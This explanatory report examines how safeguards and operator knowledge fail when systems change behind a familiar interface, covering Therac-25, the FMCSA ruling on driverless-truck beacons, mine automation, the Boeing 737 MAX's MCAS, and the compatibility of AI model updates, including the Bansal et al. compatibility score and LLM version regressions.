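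AECL's first safety analysis of the Therac-25 did not include the software, although the software had almost full responsibility for safety, as Wilfrid Laurier University's *The Therac-25 Incidents* points out. When problems began, the investigation assumed a hardware cause and examined only the hardware. Looking there made sense when hardware was a machine's main protection, but software had taken over most of that role in the Therac-25.

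The Therac-25 case is limited as evidence because it mainly concerns what the manufacturer believed. It does not show that hospital staff misjudged the machine because its controls resembled an older model's. The case is also unusual because it involved coding errors. Leveson and Turner note that most computer-related accidents involve faulty requirements, such as an omitted condition. The mine's problem may be closer to a faulty requirement, since its manual would not cover the lost data link even if everyone followed it perfectly.

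Hardware backups have not become a dependable safeguard either. In *The Therac-25*, Leveson looks back after thirty years and observes that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them. A reviewer who sees an interlock on a drawing therefore has to find out what operates it.

### Warning triangles for trucks without drivers

A dispute over US trucking rules shows what can happen when a hazard is unchanged but the old safeguard needs a person. Other motorists can run into a stopped truck whether or not it has a driver. Federal rules require the driver to switch on the hazard lights and, within ten minutes, put out warning devices, usually three reflective triangles. According to Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026), the driver normally places one about 10 feet from the truck and the others about 100 feet away in each direction.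 Near a curve or the crest of a hill, the driver has to place them differently so that approaching motorists are warned in time.

A mine with no drivers automatically complies with a rule about driver rest, so the rule can stay in the manual unnoticed. A rule that requires drivers to put out warning triangles is harder to overlook, because a truck with nobody on board cannot comply. The companies therefore had to raise the problem with the regulator before they could run driverless trucks freely.

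Waymo and Aurora, two developers of automated driving systems, asked to use flashing amber beacons on the cab instead, in an application that FMCSA published in March 2023. They also needed relief from a second rule, which generally requires exterior lamps to burn steadily. The exemption would cover Level 4 trucks, which drive themselves without human help within defined conditions.

The companies argued that beacons come on immediately, while triangles may take ten minutes to appear, and that a second power supply could guard against electrical failure. They offered two studies. In Waymo's, 48 people encountered a stopped truck while driving on a test track. In Aurora's, sensors on a truck parked beside a Texas interstate recorded how more than 7,000 passing vehicles reacted. Aurora reported that similar proportions of motorists reacted to beacons and to triangles, at similar distances.

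FMCSA refused the exemption in December 2024. The law requires an exemption to be likely to achieve at least the safety level of the existing rule, and the agency found that the studies did not show this. On a curve in daylight, 9 of 12 drivers in Waymo's study detected and recognised the truck with beacons, compared with 12 of 12 for triangles. In Aurora's study, beacons drew slightly more reactions overall but fewer in five of the eight combinations of road and light. Aurora had tested them for only about 64 minutes in total.

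The result on the curve is only limited evidence against the beacons. If the two devices were equally good, all three misses among the 24 drivers would still fall on the beacon side about one time in nine. But the companies had to show that the beacons were good enough, and the study was too small to show that either.

The agency's more serious objection was to what the studies had measured. Neither included a stopped truck with no warning device, so drivers might have been reacting to the truck itself. People had also apparently switched on the beacons in both studies, which left open whether an automated system would do so reliably and on time. The agency also objected to the breadth of the request, which covered every operator of such trucks in the country and "any configuration of similar effectiveness".

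Familiarity also played a part. Waymo acknowledged in its study that the beacons were new to the participants, which might have affected their behaviour. An unusual light may attract attention at first but lose its effect once motorists see it every day, a concern raised by some people who commented on the application. Participants generally preferred the beacons, but of the ten who said which device was better for signalling a stopped truck, eight chose triangles.

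Aurora went ahead with its plans and replied in *Standing Up for Safety* that the refusal would not prevent it from complying with the existing rules when it launched driverless trucks in April 2025. Its solution was to keep the triangles and send a person to set them out. In a statement that Land Line printed, the company explained that its trucks were often about ten minutes apart and that some had people aboard, so another truck could often bring someone to a stopped one. This preserved the old protection for passing motorists, but somebody again had to walk along the highway, a hazard that the driverless truck had removed.

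Aurora also sued, and dropped the case in 2025 when the agency granted a temporary waiver. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026) summarises the company's next application, which includes its record under the waiver. Between October 2025 and January 2026, 34 trucks drove more than 500,000 miles and used the beacons when they stopped. Aurora reported no malfunctions and no collisions involving a stopped truck with its beacons on.

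The mileage makes this evidence seem stronger than it is, because a beacon matters only while the truck is stopped, and the beacons were on for less than ten hours in total. Even if beacons led to a crash about every three hours on average, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none in ten hours. No operator had reported a crash under the waivers by April 2026 either, which is somewhat reassuring, but detecting a risk of rare collisions takes far more hours of observation.

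On 7 October 2026 the agency granted a five-year exemption, open to any Level 4 operator that gives notice and meets the conditions. The beacons must face forwards and backwards, come on within five minutes and have a redundant power source. Operators must report relevant crashes within five days and file annual reports, according to The Trucker's *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (2026). These conditions address some of the 2024 objections, particularly those about vaguely specified equipment and poor monitoring. Trucks with human drivers must still use triangles.

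The agency also relied on studies of motorists' behavior. It found that motorists began to brake or change lanes farther from the truck when they saw beacons, and that at night they braked earlier and passed more slowly, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos autorizó a los camiones sin conductor a prescindir de los* (2026).

The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which publishes Land Line, still considers beacons an inadequate replacement for triangles. It asked what would happen if a truck lay on its side or its lights failed. Land Line quotes the agency as replying in 2026 that triangles can also fall over or end up in the wrong place, and that it had no data suggesting that beacons fail more often in such cases. In 2024, however, the agency had counted missing data against the beacons, criticising the applicants for not showing how they would perform on an overturned truck.

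The dispute has continued despite the exemption. In September 2026 a van driver, Kostas Giannoulias, asked a federal appeals court to review the earlier waivers. On 5 October the court refused to suspend them in the meantime, and the same day he asked it to reconsider, citing material from an Aurora employee. Aurora is still expanding, and on 28 October it told shareholders that it expected to have 200 driverless trucks operating by the end of the year, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*. With more trucks, the crash reports should provide better evidence about the beacons than either study did.

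### Evidence from mines

Driverless vehicles have been used much more in mines than on highways. In 2026 Komatsu commissioned its 1,000th autonomous haul truck, at a Nevada gold mine. In Canadian Mining Journal's *Mining giant Komatsu reaches 1,000th autonomous haul truck*, the mine's owner, Barrick, credits the technology with making jobs safer and more skilled. EACON claims to have automated more than 2,500 trucks, which have driven 120 million kilometres.

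These figures show how widely the technology has spread, but not which hazards fell and which appeared. To find that out, a mine would have to count accidents by cause before and after the change and adjust for the amount of work done. Otherwise, a drop in crashes by tired drivers could hide a rise in collisions after a sensor failed, or a few dramatic sensor failures could obscure a large improvement.

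South African mine railways have undergone a less complete change. Their locomotives still have drivers, but mining companies have added sensors that should prevent collisions between locomotives even if a driver makes a mistake. According to Daily Maverick's *Implats suspends Rustenburg operations after two fatal locomotive accidents* (2026), rail equipment killed eight people in the country's mines in 2017 and two a year in 2023 and 2024. Deaths then rose to six in 2025, with four more in 2026 by late July.

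The early fall is what one would hope for from the sensors, but the figures do not separate collisions from other rail accidents, and numbers this small vary a good deal by chance. Dushendra Naidoo, head of safety at the Minerals Council, the industry body that supplied the figures, attributes the recent rise to human error, either poor maintenance of the new systems or a lack of understanding of them. If he is right, part of the hazard has moved from driving to maintenance, which a rule about driving would not address.

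One of the 2026 accidents fits his explanation. On 24 July, a wagon derailed underground at the platinum producer Implats' Rustenburg operations. While a crew was trying to put it back on the rails, another locomotive ran into a stationary locomotive. The company stopped work across Rustenburg, where it employs about 51,500 people, until 28 July. Its spokesperson, Johan Theron, said that the sensors should have cut the power even if a driver had wanted to collide. Investigators still had to find out whether staff had maintained the sensors and set them up correctly.

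## The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing worked for years to keep its 737 MAX like the aircraft it replaced, the 737 Next Generation (NG), whereas the mine dispatcher's screen stayed the same because nobody redesigned it. Boeing promised airlines that NG pilots could switch to the MAX without simulator training. But the MAX had a new automatic function, MCAS, which the pilots' manual did not describe. In October 2018 and March 2019, two of the aircraft crashed after MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. The crashes killed 346 people.

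Much of what we know about Boeing's reasoning comes from internal emails quoted in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report and strongly criticized both Boeing and the regulator, so the documents they quote are stronger evidence than their conclusions.

### One type rating for every 737

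A *type rating* is an entry on a pilot's licence that permits them to fly a particular type of large aircraft. Moving to a different type usually requires a long course with many hours in a simulator. The *Flight Standardization Board Report* (2020) from the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists a single rating, B-737, for every passenger version from the 737-100 of the 1960s to the MAX.

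Pilots who move between versions under the same rating still need *differences training*, which covers only what distinguishes the new version from one they already know. The FAA sets the minimum training at one of five levels:

| Level | When the FAA uses it | Typical training |
|---|---|---|
| A | Minor differences, with no safety impact if a pilot forgets them | A revised manual page or a bulletin |
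| B | Systems that work in a similar way, but that pilots need to understand | A lecture, video or computer tutorial |
| C | A system that pilots must practise on a device | An interactive course or cockpit procedures trainer |
| D | Manoeuvres that combine several skills in real time | A flight training device or basic simulator |
| E | Large differences, usually in how the aircraft handles | An advanced simulator or the aircraft itself |

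The level of training required depends partly on how similar the systems are, so a manufacturer that wants to keep training cheap has a reason to present a new function as a variation on an old one.

Airlines save a good deal by staying at Level B. In January 2020 there were only 34 full-motion MAX simulators in the world. Southwest had three for nearly 10,000 pilots, and American had one for its 4,200 737 pilots, so a simulator requirement could have delayed the aircraft's introduction for years. An airline with both versions can also schedule a pilot to fly an NG in the morning and a MAX in the afternoon.

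Boeing also benefited from certifying the MAX as a new version of an existing design. Under the US *changed product rule*, a manufacturer that alters a certified aircraft must generally meet current safety standards. It may use older standards for areas the change does not affect, or where meeting the current ones would be impractical or add little to safety. In March 2017 the FAA approved the MAX by amending the 737's certificate.

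The promise of easy training became an argument for keeping older features. In May 2015, the FAA office in Seattle that assesses pilot training complained in a memo that Boeing had been resisting the latest certification rules for three years because of their effect on crew training.

### What MCAS did

In 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient A320, and Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it fitted larger, more efficient engines to the 737. The 737 was designed to sit low because in the 1960s passengers often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted luggage by hand. The engines on the previous generation, the 737 NG, were only 17 inches above the ground, so Boeing had to mount the new ones higher and farther forward.

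This changed how the aircraft behaved at a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which oncoming air meets the aircraft. Engine thrust could then raise the nose further and bring the aircraft closer to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In a steep test turn, pilots also felt the control column slacken, although FAA rules require a smooth force. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem. It then added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

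In the version that was in service at the time of the crashes, MCAS worked as follows:

1. **Input.** The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them at a time.
2. **Trigger.** If the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the sensor gave a high reading, MCAS activated without any command from them.
3. **Command.** It moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.
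4. **Repetition.** The pilots could interrupt it with the electric trim switches, which also move the stabilizer. If the reading was still high, MCAS soon started again.

MCAS helped when the angle of attack really was too high, but when the sensor was wrong, MCAS repeatedly pushed a normally flying aircraft toward the ground.

A Boeing engineer questioned MCAS's reliance on a single sensor in 2015, and in 2016 others raised concerns about false readings and repeated activation. The House committee found that their colleagues did not investigate these concerns thoroughly and in some cases dismissed them. The chief project engineer told the committee's staff that when he approved the design, he did not know that MCAS used one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

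### How likeness became a design goal

From early in the programme, Boeing wanted pilots moving from the NG to the MAX to need no more than Level B training. In May 2013 the chief project engineer set the limit at 16 hours, and he later called Level B "a design objective".

Boeing already had a financial incentive to meet this goal. Under a December 2011 contract, it would pay Southwest $1 million for each MAX delivered if pilots could not fly the two aircraft interchangeably, and would cover training expenses beyond 10 hours. The House committee estimates that a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. This seems to include 115 aircraft that Southwest had the option to buy but had not ordered. Without them, the figure would be about $280 million, which is still a strong incentive. The two most senior managers of the MAX programme said they were largely unaware of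 the contract.

Boeing also promised publicly in July 2014 that NG pilots would not need a simulator course, two years before the FAA decided the question. Two months earlier, before a briefing to the FAA, the 737's chief technical pilot had written that Boeing wanted to emphasise how similarly the two aircraft handled rather than what had changed.

In spring 2013, Boeing employees discussed what to call MCAS. An entry in the company's tracking database read, "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost", since manuals and training would have to change. The employees feared that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training. They decided to keep using the name inside Boeing but to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an older function that also moves the stabilizer automatically. A Boeing employee who did certification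 work on the FAA's behalf accepted the plan.

This description was technically accurate, because MCAS is part of the speed trim system. Boeing also maintains that it repeatedly told regulators and customers about MCAS by name and called it new. But the label drew attention to what MCAS had in common with the rest of that system. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, found that disconnected groups at the FAA had each received fragments of information, which made the implications hard to see. It also found that MCAS differed in an important way, because it used the stabilizer to change how the control column felt rather than to trim the aircraft. The panel thought that a proper review of this new use would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the column.

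The training goal affected the aircraft's equipment too. Boeing left out a synthetic airspeed indicator, partly because it might have led to simulator training. Boeing also dropped a proposed MCAS warning light and used the existing Speed Trim light instead. The proposed light would have come on when MCAS failed to activate, so it might not have warned the crews in the two crashes, where MCAS activated when it shouldn't have. But every MAX pilot would have learned from the light that MCAS existed.

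Programme managers defended the MAX's similarity to the older 737 NG as a safety measure. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme, gave the House committee the example of a pilot who flies an NG from Houston to Kansas City and then a MAX to Detroit. If the two aircraft look and handle alike, the pilot does not have to keep track of which one they are flying.

This is a good argument, and part of it is supported by research on negative transfer, which shows that people make more mistakes when the controls of two similar machines work differently. However, the argument justifies making the aircraft alike. It doesn't justify leaving out information about a remaining difference. The pilot in Leverkuhn's example could have flown both aircraft the same way and still practised an MCAS failure in a simulator.

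### What the pilots learned

On 30 March 2016, the programme's senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS much more power over the stabilizer. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual, saying it operated only far outside normal flight. The FAA agreed, but its staff who decided on pilot training did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash.

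Boeing's reason was sound as long as MCAS worked properly, because airline pilots seldom reach such high angles. But a faulty sensor could activate MCAS during an ordinary climb. Boeing had decided what pilots needed to know based only on when MCAS was supposed to operate.

In 2015, the FAA's Seattle staff doubted that computer-based training would be enough. They listed six new systems that might require more, but MCAS was not among them. In August 2016, after test flights, the FAA chose Level B training. It believed Boeing had resolved its concerns about the six systems.

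NG pilots could therefore qualify with a computer course that the FAA estimated would take about two hours. The changes listed in the current FAA table of differences include larger display screens, a new landing gear lever, relocated switches, revised warning lights and electronically controlled spoilers (panels on the wings that reduce lift). The pilots did not learn about MCAS, and in January 2017 Boeing asked the FAA to remove it from the differences tables as well.

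The manual also described an alert that would appear when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a defect, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which more than 80% of customers' aircraft lacked. By the time of the first crash, about 200 MAX aircraft were flying without a working alert. Boeing had known about the defect for over a year, but had put off the repair and had not told its customers.

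Boeing and the FAA did not consider the alert critical to safety, but Indonesia's accident investigators concluded that without it the crew lacked valid information about what was wrong. A pilot who trusted the manual could have inferred from the missing alert that the sensors agreed.

### The assumption about a runaway stabilizer

Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. It assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the failure as a *runaway stabilizer*, an emergency 737 pilots already knew, and follow the existing procedure. In a runaway stabilizer, the stabilizer keeps moving without a command, and the pilots use two cutout switches to disconnect its electric motor. If Boeing was right, pilots would not need to know about MCAS, because the same procedure would also work for a false activation.

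Boeing had some evidence against this. In 2012 one of its own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator, and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing's hazard assessment also found that a pilot who reacted that slowly could not stop the aircraft from going too fast. One pilot's result could not show how most pilots would react, but it was a reason to test more pilots. Boeing did not share the result with the FAA.

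The tests also made the failure simpler than it would be in flight. In recommendations published in September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board noted that Boeing had simulated the movement of the stabilizer but not the faulty sensor behind it, so the pilots in the simulator did not have to deal with the other alerts that such a sensor sets off. The board asked the FAA to require Boeing to consider how the combined alerts would affect a crew's response.

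Three crews met the failure in service:

| | Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty sensor | Fitted that day, 21 degrees out | The same sensor | Failed after a normal take-off |
| MCAS activations | Repeated | More than 20 | 4 |
| Boeing's notice to operators about MCAS | Not yet sent | Not yet sent | Sent four months earlier |
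| Outcome | Landed safely | Crashed after 13 minutes; 189 deaths | Crashed after 6 minutes; 157 deaths |

On 28 October the crew received warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, was active throughout the flight. An off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat recognised what the stabilizer was doing and told the crew to use the cutout switches. They did, and flew on to Jakarta.

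The flight partly supports Boeing's assumption, since the old procedure worked even though nobody on board had heard of MCAS. But the suggestion to use it came from a third pilot, who didn't have to fly the aircraft or deal with the alerts. After landing, the captain reported to his airline that the speed trim system had been running in the wrong direction. He had explained the new function's behaviour in terms of the old one, as the dispatcher does with a slowing truck.

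The next day's crew had the same faulty sensor and similar alerts, but no third pilot and no record that the earlier crew had used the switches. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before they lost control. An ordinary runaway moves the stabilizer continuously, but MCAS stopped each time the pilots trimmed against it and later started again, so they could easily have thought each time that they had dealt with the problem.

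The Ethiopian crew did use the cutout switches. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the stabilizer prevented them from turning the manual trim wheel that should have moved it. They apparently restored electric power to use the trim motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Recognising the failure was not enough, because the procedure was difficult to complete at that speed.

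### Maintenance, training and airmanship

Some officials put more of the blame on the airlines and their crews. In February 2019, Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told leaders of the committee that the Lion Air crash was a one-off event caused by poor pilot performance.

The official reports describe serious mistakes by people other than Boeing's designers, especially in maintenance. A repair shop in Florida had approved the Lion Air sensor for use although its readings were off by 21 degrees, and the test after installation did not detect the error. Investigators found that the photographs the mechanic supplied as proof of his work showed a different aircraft. The captain of the 28 October flight did not record in the maintenance log that the stick shaker had activated or that the cutout switches had been used. The crash might not have happened if any of these things had gone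 differently.

The evidence about the pilots' experience and training is mixed. Each Lion Air pilot had flown 737s for more than 4,000 hours. The Ethiopian captain had flown them for over 5,500 hours, including 103 on the MAX, but reportedly had not trained on his airline's MAX simulator. His first officer had only 207 hours on the 737. Hours alone do not show how well a pilot handles an emergency, and Mauro and colleagues found that experience made no measurable difference to how well pilots explained automation.

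The House committee agrees that pilot performance often contributes to accidents, but replies that under the FAA's own guidance, a manufacturer must consider whether crews can cope with a failure without exceptional skill or strength. Robert Sumwalt, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board, said that a company selling aircraft all over the world has to be sure that pilots in those places know how to operate them.

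This reply is persuasive because mechanics sometimes install bad parts and crews leave things out of logs, and a safe design has to tolerate such mistakes. But it does not excuse the airlines, since better maintenance and record-keeping would have given the second Lion Air crew a much better chance.

### What changed before the MAX flew again

MCAS became widely known only gradually. On 6 November 2018 Boeing sent out a bulletin about false sensor readings and unwanted stabilizer movement, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day, but neither document mentioned MCAS. Boeing described the system to operators on 10 November, but as late as January 2019 the company argued that leaving MCAS out of the training documents was still justified.

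The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019, after the second crash. In January 2020 Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

Boeing also redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors, to activate only once each time the angle is too high, and to leave the pilots enough control to counteract it. By the time the aircraft returned to service in late 2020, the FAA required special training on the ground and in a simulator. The simulator sessions include:

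- flying the aircraft by hand while MCAS activates near a stall
- dealing with a runaway stabilizer and then trimming by hand
- trimming by hand during an approach, a go-around and a level-off
- handling a false angle-of-attack reading during take-off, along with the alerts it causes
- landing after a new monitor has detected a fault in the automatic trim.

The instructions for a runaway stabilizer now address the difficulty that the Ethiopian crew faced. Pilots learn how speed affects the force on the stabilizer, and that they should try to relieve the force on the column with electric trim before they cut power to the trim motor.

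Some of the new training also applies to pilots of the older 737 NG, who must practise with false angle-of-attack readings at least every 36 months. The accidents had exposed a weakness in pilots' knowledge of that aircraft too.

In the FAA's table of differences, MCAS still has a Level B rating, with no change in flight characteristics or procedures. The new simulator training appears separately, as a special requirement marked with an asterisk, so a reader who looked only at the MCAS row would still conclude that a computer tutorial was enough.

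Congress responded in 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. One section of the act ordered an expert review of the assumptions that manufacturers and the FAA make about pilots, including how quickly they respond when a failure sets off several conflicting alerts. The review also had to consider differences in pilot training around the world and how new technology interacts with the unchanged parts of an aircraft certified as a new version of an old one. The section did not set a new standard for reaction times.

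In *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations and their Impact on Human Factors* (2023), the General Aviation Manufacturers Association analysed 12 documents that followed the accidents. It found that there was still no guidance on how to check a hazard assessment's assumptions about pilots' behaviour. It recommended that manufacturers develop a method for documenting these assumptions and testing them with a representative set of pilots.

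GAMA also advised manufacturers to test how crews respond to a failure both in isolation and in combination with other cockpit systems, including systems that had not changed. This would address the weakness in Boeing's simulator tests and prevent manufacturers from assuming that an old procedure is still adequate just because nobody has altered it.

As a trade body, GAMA has an interest in who writes the rules. It judged that existing methods or guidance met many of the original recommendations, and in some cases it preferred an industry method to new official guidance. Regulators were working on guidance at the time. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency had published a memo on human factors in hazard assessments in 2022, and the FAA had released a draft on system design and analysis for comment that December.

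### A hidden change and a design flaw

The MAX resembles the mine in that the new aircraft seemed familiar, it could fail in a new way, and its maker relied on an old procedure to deal with that failure. The emails also show that commercial pressure can keep a difference out of the manual, even if habit has not misled anyone in the cockpit.

It is harder to say how much the concealment of MCAS contributed to the deaths. The crew of the 28 October flight survived without knowing about MCAS, and the Ethiopian crew crashed four months after Boeing had told operators about it. Knowing about MCAS therefore seems to have been neither necessary nor sufficient for survival. But the Ethiopian airline had received written notices, not simulator training on an MCAS failure, so the crash is not evidence that proper training would have been useless.

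Because of a design flaw, a single faulty sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. This would have been dangerous even in an aircraft that looked completely new. A pilot who had never heard of MCAS would be in much less danger with the redesigned version.

The accidents also differ from the one at the steelworks, where the operator probably died because of the habit itself. Using the cutout switches was a correct response on both the NG and the MAX. The Lion Air crew had difficulty recognising that they needed to use them, and the Ethiopian crew had difficulty using them in time.

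MCAS was also just one automatic function in an aircraft with two pilots, who could feel it working against them within seconds. The dispatcher supervises her trucks from a distance and may get no such warning.

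## Software and AI updates behind the same screen

Pilots who moved to the 737 MAX knew they were boarding a different aircraft. An overnight software update can change how a system fails but leave its screen the same, so the operator may not know the next morning that anything has changed. This happens often with AI models, because developers usually improve a model by retraining it, and the retrained model may be more accurate overall but wrong in cases that the old one got right.

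### How a better model makes new mistakes

A *classifier* is a model that sorts cases into categories, such as patients who will or will not soon return to hospital. Developers train it on examples with known answers, adjusting it to reduce its *loss*, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. The loss depends only on the new model's output and the true answer, not on what the previous model did.

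Suppose a retrained model fixes 50 of the old model's mistakes but makes 20 new ones. A test of average accuracy shows only the net gain of 30 correct cases. Someone who has used the old model for a year may not notice the 50 fixes, because she had learned to check those cases anyway. The 20 new mistakes matter more to her, because they occur in cases she has stopped checking.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to measure whether an AI update still works with the user's mental model of when to trust the AI. The idea comes from software engineering, where an update is backward compatible if it still works with programs written for the old version.

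Their *compatibility score* is the share of the cases an old model got right that its replacement also gets right:

*C* = (cases that both models get right) ÷ (cases that the old model gets right)

In symbols, let *h*₁ be the old model and *h*₂ the new one, and let *A* be 1 when a model's answer to case *x* is right and 0 when it is wrong. Then

*C*(*h*₁, *h*₂) = Σ *A*(*x*, *h*₁(*x*)) · *A*(*x*, *h*₂(*x*)) ÷ Σ *A*(*x*, *h*₁(*x*)),

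where both sums run over all the test cases. A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors.

### A doctor with a more accurate model

Bansal and colleagues illustrate the problem with a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will be readmitted to hospital. She uses the predictions to decide who should join a costly support programme. The system is 95% accurate, and over a year she learns she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a model that is 98% accurate but, unknown to the doctor, makes errors on elderly patients.

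The paper gives no other numbers. Suppose the doctor sees 1,000 patients, and that the old model erred only on younger patients while the new one errs only on older ones. Suppose too that she checks every prediction for a younger patient and catches every error, but accepts every prediction for an older one.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on younger patients | 50 | 0 |
| Errors on older patients | 0 | 20 |
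| Errors the doctor catches | 50 | 0 |
| Errors she misses | 0 | 20 |
| Accuracy of the model alone | 95% | 98% |
| Accuracy of doctor and model together | 100% | 98% |

The doctor spends as much time checking as before, but she is checking for a hazard that no longer exists, like the mine that keeps its fatigue checks for driverless trucks. She finds nothing, and may take this as proof of how good the new model is.

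The compatibility score barely reflects the problem. The old model was right about 950 patients, and the new one is right about 930 of them, so the score is 930/950, or 97.9%. That reassuring-looking score is the lowest the new model could have, because it makes only 20 errors in total and all of them are on patients the old model got right. If its errors had been scattered at random over all the patients, the expected score would have been almost the same, at 98%.

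The score also doesn't depend on whether the doctor would catch the errors. Another new model might make its 20 errors on younger patients whom the old model had judged correctly. Its score would be 97.9% too, but the doctor would catch every error. A hospital would need to know which patients the new errors affect as well as how many errors there are.

The paper's definition of a *locally compatible* update comes closer to this. It requires the updated model to give the right answer in every case where the old model was right and the user trusted it. The model that fails on younger patients meets this condition, but the one that fails on older patients does not. To apply the definition, a developer has to know in which cases each user trusts the model. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too difficult when many people use the same system, and they offer the compatibility score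 as a more practical substitute.

They also say that the score is 0 if all of the new model's errors are new, but this doesn't follow from their formula. In the example, all 20 errors are new and the score is still close to 1. The score is 0 only if the new model fails in every case that the old one got right.

### Testing people with an improved assistant

To test whether incompatible updates harm people's decisions, Bansal and colleagues built an online game in which a player and an AI assistant called Marvin inspect boxes for defects. Marvin recommends an answer for each box. The player can accept it or press "compute", which always gives the right answer but earns nothing. Accepting a right answer earns 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents.

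The researchers assigned the true labels at random, so players could not get better at inspecting boxes. They could only learn to predict when Marvin would be wrong. For example, Marvin might fail on every box that was both blue and square. At the start, Marvin was right 80% of the time, and a player who accepted all of its answers would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0).

Each game lasted 150 rounds. At round 75, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85% in three groups:

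- In one group, Marvin still failed on the same kind of box.
- In another, the update was compatible. Marvin might now fail only on boxes that were small as well as blue and square, so there were no new errors.
- In the third group, the update was incompatible, and Marvin failed on some boxes that it had previously got right.

The compatible update improved the teams' results, but the incompatible one left them worse off than teams whose assistant had not improved, because the players had to relearn when to trust Marvin.

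The size of the penalty helps explain this. A player who knew exactly when Marvin was wrong would earn an average of 3.2 cents a round before the update and 3.4 cents after. Over the remaining 75 rounds, that improvement would add at most 15 cents, less than the player would lose by accepting a single new error. Bansal and colleagues chose the payments to imitate work in which mistakes have serious consequences. Where the consequences are minor, the same update might well do more good than harm.

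The players saw the result of every round, so they could notice the change and adjust. The doctor, like the dispatcher, would get much less feedback, and might never hear about a patient who went to another hospital. But her medical knowledge might help her notice an odd prediction, while the players could judge Marvin only by its record.

Of the experiments described so far, this one is closest to the problem of a shared interface, because the game looked the same after the update but the assistant failed in different ways. It supports a link between a hidden change in failures and worse decisions. It does not show that the unchanged screen caused the worse decisions, because no group received the same update with a new screen.

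### Keeping the old model's successes

Bansal and colleagues also measured how compatible ordinary retraining is. For each of three tasks, they trained one model on 200 examples and another on 5,000. The tasks were predicting whether a convict would commit another crime, whether a borrower would fail to repay, and whether a patient would die in hospital. They used two types of model for each task and averaged the results over 500 runs.

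The later model had a better predictive score in all six comparisons, but compatibility, the share of the earlier model's correct cases that the later model also got right, ranged from 40% to 76%. The lowest compatibility came from a simple statistical model of hospital deaths. Its predictive score rose from 0.68 to 0.77, yet it failed on 60% of the cases its predecessor had got right. A neural network for the same task had the highest compatibility, at 76%.

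These figures probably overstate the problem for a mature product, because a model trained on 200 examples is a weak starting point and few developers would replace a product with one trained on 25 times as much data. The predictive score is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. This is different from accuracy, because a model can rank patients better and still give more wrong yes-or-no answers, depending on the risk level above which it answers yes.

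The paper's remedy is to add a penalty for new errors to the loss. If *L* is the ordinary loss on an example, the new loss is

*L*c = *L* + λ*D*,

where *D* equals *L* if the old model got the example right and 0 if it did not. The developer chooses λ, the weight of the penalty. In effect, the examples that the old model got right count 1 + λ times, and all the others count once.

If the new model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5, the ordinary loss is about 0.69. With λ set to 1, the loss stays at 0.69 if the old model got the example wrong, but doubles to 1.39 if the old model got it right. Training will therefore do more to avoid mistakes on examples the old model got right.

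The penalty raised compatibility. With a moderate λ, a developer could remove some of the new errors with little loss of predictive performance. Beyond a certain point, further compatibility required a clear loss of performance.

Bansal and colleagues also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities. This worked less well, because the old model was less accurate and its probabilities were less reliable. One version copied the old model's mistakes as well as its correct predictions.

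The penalty has the same limitation as the score, since it treats all of the old model's successes alike. In the hospital, an error on an older patient does more harm than one on a younger patient, because the doctor won't catch it. A developer who knew this could give older patients more weight.

### Language models

Large language models, which generate text in response to written requests, have made the question more pressing because companies replace them so often. Replacing one can be as simple as changing the model's name in a line of code. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) describes this as common practice and says it relies on the assumption that the newer model will do at least as well at everything with the same instructions.

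Two studies from 2026 suggest this assumption is unsafe. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared older and newer versions of freely downloadable Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma models on the same multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems and programming tasks. They call a case a *negative flip* if the old version was right and the new one is wrong. Their negative flip rate is the share of the old version's right answers that the new version gets wrong, so it equals 1 − *C*.

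Five of the updates were between versions of similar ability. They raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points, but each also caused failures on tasks that the older version had solved. The ranges that Sheng and Lu report imply that every update lost at least 8% of the previously solved tasks in one set of programming tasks, and at least almost 6% in a second set. The compatibility scores were therefore no higher than 92% and 94%. The first set was small, with only 10 to 17 flips per update.

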